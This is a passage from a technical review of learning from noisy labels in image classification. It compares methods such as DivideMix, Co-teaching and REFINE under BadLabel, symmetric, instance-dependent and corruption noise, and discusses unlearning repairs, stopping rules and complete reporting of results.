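Under BadLabel noise, the peak accuracy of standard training is close to the share of correct labels, never more than about three points below it. A network that learned the pattern in the noisy labels perfectly and repeated it on new images would have accuracy equal to that share. Under symmetric noise the errors have no pattern to repeat, so at 40% noise standard training peaks at 79.9% and drops to 64.8% only when it memorises individual images. Under 40% BadLabel noise it peaks at 58.8% and ends at 55.7%. Stopping early gains little in that case, because the network never goes through a phase in which it mostly ignores the wrong labels.

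DivideMix and ProMix strengthen whichever pattern a network learns first, so accuracy rises above the share of correct labels if that pattern is the true one and falls below it if not. ProMix's accuracy is 15 points above the first row's at 20% noise and 12 points below it at 40%.

A simple case shows how the change can be so abrupt. Suppose that half of the images in a class are clear and that BadLabel flips labels only in that half. At 20% noise, it mislabels 40% of the clear images, so the true label is still the most common among them. At 40% noise, it mislabels 80% of them. ProMix's accuracy also drops sharply on MNIST, from 99.7% at 20% noise to 69.4% at 40%. Its success at 20% noise also depends on the network, since it reaches only 85.3% on CIFAR-10 with a 40-layer DenseNet in place of the usual one.

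At 80% noise, DivideMix and ProMix score below 10%, which is about what random guessing or an untrained network would get. A network at 6.9% must therefore have learned something about the images. It can group dogs together, but it has learned to give most of them the wrong label. BadLabel leaves about a fifth of the labels correct, mostly on images that the generating network classified with low confidence, so a typical dog in the test set resembles the mislabelled training dogs more than the correctly labelled ones. The table shows the best score over all epochs, so DivideMix did not reach 10% at the end of any epoch. Negative label smoothing, which is not in the table, had fallen to 3.2% by the end of training.

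### Can a network learn from labels that are mostly wrong?

Whether a method works under other kinds of noise depends on how the wrong labels are distributed. When 80% of labels are wrong, the true label is still the most common one in its class only if each wrong label accounts for less than a quarter of the errors. Symmetric noise with ten classes easily meets this condition because each wrong label gets a ninth of the errors, and DivideMix scores 82.0% at this 80% noise rate. BadLabel tends to give similar images the same wrong label, so among images that clearly show dogs, one wrong label can be many times more common than "dog".

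The labels alone are then not enough to recover the true class names, for the same reason as when cats and dogs swap labels more than half the time. But the network can often still learn which images belong together, because the images are intact and the label errors are consistent. A handful of checked images per class would supply the missing names, unless the noise has also merged classes, for example by giving dogs and cats the same wrong label.

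At 80% noise, Robust DivideMix scores 27.4%, which is above both chance and the share of correct labels. It does this by assuming that the labels a network fits most confidently are the wrong ones, an assumption that doesn't come from the data. With the step size λ set to 0.2, the value for ordinary noise, instead of 1.0, it scores 6.1%.

A benchmark can accidentally exceed the noise rate at which the true label stops being the most common one. Ma and colleagues tested ten methods on PathMNIST, which has about 90,000 training images of bowel tissue in nine classes. At 90% symmetric noise, standard training peaked at 13.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 11%, and CoDis, a relative of Co-teaching, ended at 1.6%. They count this as a failure of existing methods under severe noise. They describe a random draw that can return the true class, but the denominator in their formula is for a draw that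 excludes it. If the draw excludes it, 10% of a class's images keep the true label and 11.25% get each of the eight wrong labels, so every wrong label is more common than the right one. CoDis's score suggests that this happened, because it is far below chance. If the draw had included the true class, 20% of the images would have had the true label and 10% each wrong label, and about 90,000 images would probably have been enough to learn from.

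### Wrong labels from damaged images

CILN produces wrong labels by damaging images and having a pool of models classify them. Islam and colleagues trained three methods on these labels and on labels from the rater benchmark of Gu and colleagues, at similar noise rates. They always trained on the undamaged images, so only the labels differ. The table gives each method's percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, averaged over three runs.

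| Source of the errors | Wrong labels | Standard training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters, low noise | 10.8% | 84.4 | 85.6 | 69.2 |
| Frost, mild | 10.1% | 85.0 | 86.8 | 71.9 |
| Raters, medium noise | 19.4% | 79.1 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| Snow, moderate | 19.4% | 78.9 | 84.3 | 67.6 |
| Raters, high noise | 47.8% | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Gaussian noise, moderate | 49.2% | 60.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
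| Contrast loss, severe | 47.3% | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |

At the two lower noise rates, the source of the errors makes little difference. At the rate near 48%, standard training loses about three points when the errors come from Gaussian noise instead of raters. Co-teaching loses 21 points, which takes it from slightly above standard training to well below it.

The attractor class, "frog", accounts for much of this. It has about 32% of all labels under moderate Gaussian noise, and only 24% of those are correct. Early in training, a network that had learned only how common each label is would have a loss of −log 0.32 ≈ 1.1 on every "frog" label and about 2.6 on the others. With its noise rate set to 50%, Co-teaching would keep all the "frog" labels and fill the rest of its quota from the other classes. About 61% of the labels it kept would then be wrong, compared with 49% in the whole dataset.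 Real networks soon learn more than label frequencies, but Co-teaching makes its selection early, when the frequencies matter most.

Islam and colleagues give a different explanation, that a wrong label can be the natural one for the damaged image and therefore easy to fit. This works for contrast loss, where Co-teaching scores 42.8% on clean images and 22.1% on damaged ones, but not for Gaussian noise, where the scores are 44.9% and 44.7%. Images that were already ambiguous are not the main cause either, because Co-teaching still scored only 46.4% under Gaussian noise when the benchmark kept just the images that every voter had labelled correctly before the damage.

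The DivideMix column is suspect. At 10.8% noise, DivideMix scores 69.2%, 15 points below standard training. In the BadLabel study, it scored 92.0% with instance-dependent noise and twice as many wrong labels, and it scored 95.0% on CIFAR-N's majority-vote labels, 9% of which are wrong. CILN has only 22,500 training images per setting, less than half as many as CIFAR-10, but standard training had no more than that and did much better. The most likely cause is a fault in the settings or the implementation. The CILN paper doesn't report the network or the length of training.

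DivideMix's score fell from 57.8% with the raters' labels to 45.8% with Gaussian noise, but this shows little about how well a working version would handle it. The evidence that small-loss selection fails under corruption noise comes from Co-teaching, whose results are more credible because it beat standard training in the first five rows.

### Rankings on medical images

Ma and colleagues ranked their ten methods by accuracy over the last five epochs, separately for each kind of noise. Co-teaching+ and DivideMix led under symmetric noise, while Co-teaching and CoDis led under instance-dependent noise. Under real clinical noise, the best methods were CDR and symmetric cross-entropy (SCE), which adds a reversed cross-entropy term to the ordinary one. Neither CDR nor SCE did well under heavy synthetic noise. With 50% instance-dependent noise on PathMNIST, SCE ended at 56.2% accuracy, the same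 as standard training, while Co-teaching ended at 86.5%.

The instance-dependent generator draws each image's flip rate at random and picks the wrong label with a classifier trained on the clean test images. The wrong labels are therefore plausible and concentrate on a few classes. This helps explain why standard training's best accuracy was 76.6% with 50% instance-dependent noise, compared with 93.8% with 50% symmetric noise.

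The ranking of methods also changes with the amount of noise. DermaMNIST contains about 7,000 training photographs of skin lesions in seven classes of very unequal size. With 20% instance-dependent noise, standard training ended at 80.0% accuracy, Co-teaching at 73.1% and DivideMix at 66.7%. With 50% noise, standard training ended at 55.4%, below Co-teaching at 65.7% and DivideMix at 66.9%. But Co-teaching was still worse than standard training on most classes at 50% noise, and its overall lead came from the largest class. At 20% noise, it discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare classes early in training and scored zero on both.

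Ma and colleagues made three changes to DISC, a method that selects and relabels examples by the model's confidence. They softened the labels during the first epochs, added the reverse cross-entropy term from SCE to the loss, and gave each class its own selection threshold. On the retinal photographs of DRTiD, these changes raised DISC's final accuracy from 45.2% to 57.2%, eleven points above standard training. But its best accuracy was only about one point higher than that of standard training.

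### Rankings on data with several kinds of input

Zou and Xia compared methods for selecting correctly labelled examples on food photographs with accompanying text. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on the noisy labels. Standard training scored 87.5% with 50% symmetric noise, 86.7% with 50% instance-dependent noise and 73.8% with 40% asymmetric noise.

REFINE selects training examples using image features, text features and the two combined. In each of these three spaces, it finds a direction for every class along which examples with that label stand out from the others. It then selects which spaces to use for each class, and keeps an example if its recorded label is the best match in at least one of the selected spaces. REFINE gained about 1.5 points over standard training under both symmetric and instance-dependent noise, and 9.5 points under asymmetric noise.

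The ranking of the other methods depended on the type of noise. AUM, which tracks how far the recorded label's score exceeds the other labels' scores during training, gained 1.0 point under symmetric noise and 0.4 under asymmetric noise. L2D, which feeds each example's training history to a separate detector, gained 0.4 points under symmetric noise and 6.6 under asymmetric noise.

Small-loss selection may miss much of the useful data under instance-dependent noise. In a training set with 50% such noise, from annotators who saw only some of the inputs, 11% of the correctly labelled examples had a loss above the median for the whole set. REFINE kept 56% of these difficult examples, mostly because the text or the image alone supported the label.

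On a sound-classification dataset with naturally occurring errors, the differences nearly disappeared. REFINE scored 61.0% and standard training 60.4%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 for each. Four of the other five methods did slightly worse than standard training.

### If the errors are already known

Kinds of noise differ partly in how hard it is to find the wrong labels and partly in how hard it is to undo their effects. Santana and Cordeiro isolated the second difficulty. They trained a network on noisy labels for 200 epochs, then tried to repair it in 10 more, using exact knowledge of which labels were wrong. This kind of repair, called machine unlearning, is meant to avoid retraining from scratch on the remaining data.

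The comparison covered five repair methods. NegGrad raises the loss on the mislabelled images. Fine-tuning continues training on only the correctly labelled ones. Random labelling gives each mislabelled image a new random label and trains on everything. SalUn changes mainly the weights most involved in fitting the wrong labels, and MUNBa looks for updates that balance forgetting against remembering.

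All the repair methods except NegGrad worked well. Under 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the damaged network scored 89.4%, the four successful repairs scored 92.2% to 92.8%, and full retraining scored 93.3%. Under 40% instance-dependent noise, the damaged network scored 87.5%. Fine-tuning, random labelling and SalUn raised this to between 91.7% and 92.2%, about the same as retraining, which scored 91.8%. On CIFAR-100 with 50% instance-dependent noise, random labelling came within about three points of retraining and took 1.15 minutes instead of 15.1.

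Santana and Cordeiro conclude that the right repair depends on the kind of noise, but their tables support this only in part, since many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The clearer cases are on CIFAR-100. With 80% symmetric noise, fine-tuning reached 36.5% accuracy and random labelling 32.1%, but with 30% instance-dependent noise, random labelling did better, at 65.1% to 61.4%. Foreign images are a special case, because retraining without them lowered accuracy, though the size of that effect is uncertain because the paper gives the same 95.1% for the unrepaired network with 30% and with 60% foreign images.

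The similar results after repair suggest that much of the difference between kinds of noise in other experiments comes from having to find the errors, a step these experiments skip. When the experimenters identified only some of the wrong labels, accuracy under symmetric noise rose steadily with the share identified. They did not test the effect of marking correct labels as wrong, a mistake Co-teaching makes with rare classes. On Food-101N, a real dataset of 310,000 food photographs with its errors marked, random labelling scored 73.1%, retraining 74.2% and the unrepaired network 71.3%, each in a single run.

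### Choosing when to stop

Which method is most accurate can depend on the epoch at which accuracy is measured. Ma and colleagues report accuracy at the best epoch, at the last epochs and at an epoch chosen with noisy validation data. To choose that epoch, they hold out part of the noisy training data and keep the epoch whose predictions agree best with its labels. This requires no clean labels. The table gives the results for PathMNIST with 50% instance-dependent noise.

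| Method | Best epoch | Chosen by noisy validation | Last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.6 | 76.3 | 56.5 |
| SCE | 90.4 | 90.4 | 56.2 |
| Co-teaching | 91.9 | 89.6 | 86.5 |
| DivideMix | 92.3 | 88.4 | 82.4 |

DivideMix ranks first in the first column, SCE in the second and Co-teaching in the third. SCE is the best of the four methods if the user knows when to stop training, and useless otherwise.

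Noisy validation works here because the true label is still common enough that agreement with the noisy labels rises with true accuracy. It fails when that is no longer true. At 90% instance-dependent noise, the epoch it chose for standard training scored 11.1%, compared with 15.1% for the last epochs and 20.8% for the best epoch. It also failed under real noise on the chest X-rays of CheXpert, where the three scores were 34.3%, 37.1% and 43.1%. Noisy validation would probably be misleading under BadLabel too, because the epoch that best reproduced the wrong pattern would get the highest validation score.

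### Clean labels as an extra input

Some methods are allowed a set of checked labels. Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, set aside 5,000 correctly labelled CIFAR images out of 50,000, and only 1,000 in a harder test on CIFAR-100. They use the images to learn how to correct the other labels. The difficulty is that the checked images have no noisy labels, so there are no pairs of wrong and right labels to learn from. Their method creates such pairs:

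1. Train one network with two outputs, the first on the corrected labels (at the start, simply the noisy ones) and the second on the noisy labels.
2. Use the second output to predict what noisy label each checked image would have received.
3. Train a small correction network on part of the checked set to recover the true label from that prediction and the image's features.
4. Apply the correction network to the noisy training data, mix its answers with those of earlier rounds and with the original labels, and repeat.

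The method uses the checked images that step 3 left out to set the weights of the mixture. Lin and colleagues prove that the best possible mixture has an expected loss no higher than that of any single round, so a bad round cannot make the labels worse. This guarantee assumes weights that are optimal for the whole population, but the method estimates them from a small sample.

Checked labels help most when the noisy labels alone can't determine the correct class, e.g. when most dogs carry the same wrong label. A user can also choose the stopping epoch and settings of any method with them. Comparing a method that uses checked labels with methods that don't is therefore unfair unless the other methods can at least be fine-tuned on the same 5,000 images.

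### Tuning and pretraining

A method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. At each BadLabel rate on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used the λ that gave Robust DivideMix its highest test accuracy in their own comparison. With 40% BadLabel noise, using the λ for ordinary noise instead lowers its best accuracy from 86.7% to 70.3% and its lead over DivideMix from 28 points to 12.

Santana and Cordeiro kept the settings of every repair method fixed across all kinds of noise on CIFAR. Zou and Xia likewise fixed REFINE's one numerical constant and did not give REFINE the noise rate, but their version of L2D used the known rate to decide how many examples to keep. Methods with fixed settings may score lower than they would if tuned, but their scores are closer to what a user would get.

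Pretraining can remove most of the harm from some kinds of noise but not others. In the main experiments of Zou and Xia, large pretrained networks supplied the features and only a small classifier learned from the noisy labels. On aerial photographs with captions, standard training still scored 98.3% with half of the labels flipped at random, which left selection methods little room to improve. Under 40% asymmetric noise, standard training scored 77.2% and REFINE 98.4%. Good features group similar images, but the classifier can still learn to give one class another's label. A method's strong result under symmetric noise on pretrained features may therefore be due to the features alone.

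### A complete report of one result

Robust DivideMix's score under 40% BadLabel noise can serve as an example, because Zhang and colleagues published nearly everything a reader needs, though it is split between their main text and appendix. Gathered in one place, it would look like this.

| What to state | Robust DivideMix, CIFAR-10, 40% BadLabel |
|---|---|
| How the labels went wrong | Least plausible class, according to a PreAct-ResNet18 trained on the correct labels for 120 epochs |
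| Noise rate | 40% nominal and effective |
| Training data and network | All 50,000 images; PreAct-ResNet18 from scratch, 300 epochs |
| Pretraining | None |
| Checked labels | None for training; source of the labels used for tuning not stated |
| Settings changed for this noise | λ = 0.8 and 4 warm-up epochs, instead of 0.2 and 10 |
| Last ten epochs, five runs | 86.0%, standard deviation 4.3 |
| Best epoch, five runs | 86.7%, standard deviation 3.8 |
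| Last ten epochs with λ = 0.2 | 70.1% |
| Baselines, last ten epochs | Standard training 55.7%, DivideMix 57.7% |
| Same method at nominal 40%, last ten epochs | Symmetric 94.7%, asymmetric 84.0%, instance-dependent 89.2% |
| DivideMix at nominal 40%, last ten epochs | Symmetric 94.7%, asymmetric 93.5%, instance-dependent 82.9% |

The one important gap is in the fifth row, where it is unclear whether the tuning relied on the test set. If it did, 86.0% is too optimistic for anyone who has no clean labels, and 70.1% is the safer estimate. The network that generated the noise also has the same architecture as the one that learned from it, which may affect the result. The last two rows show that Robust DivideMix scores more than nine points lower than the original under asymmetric noise.
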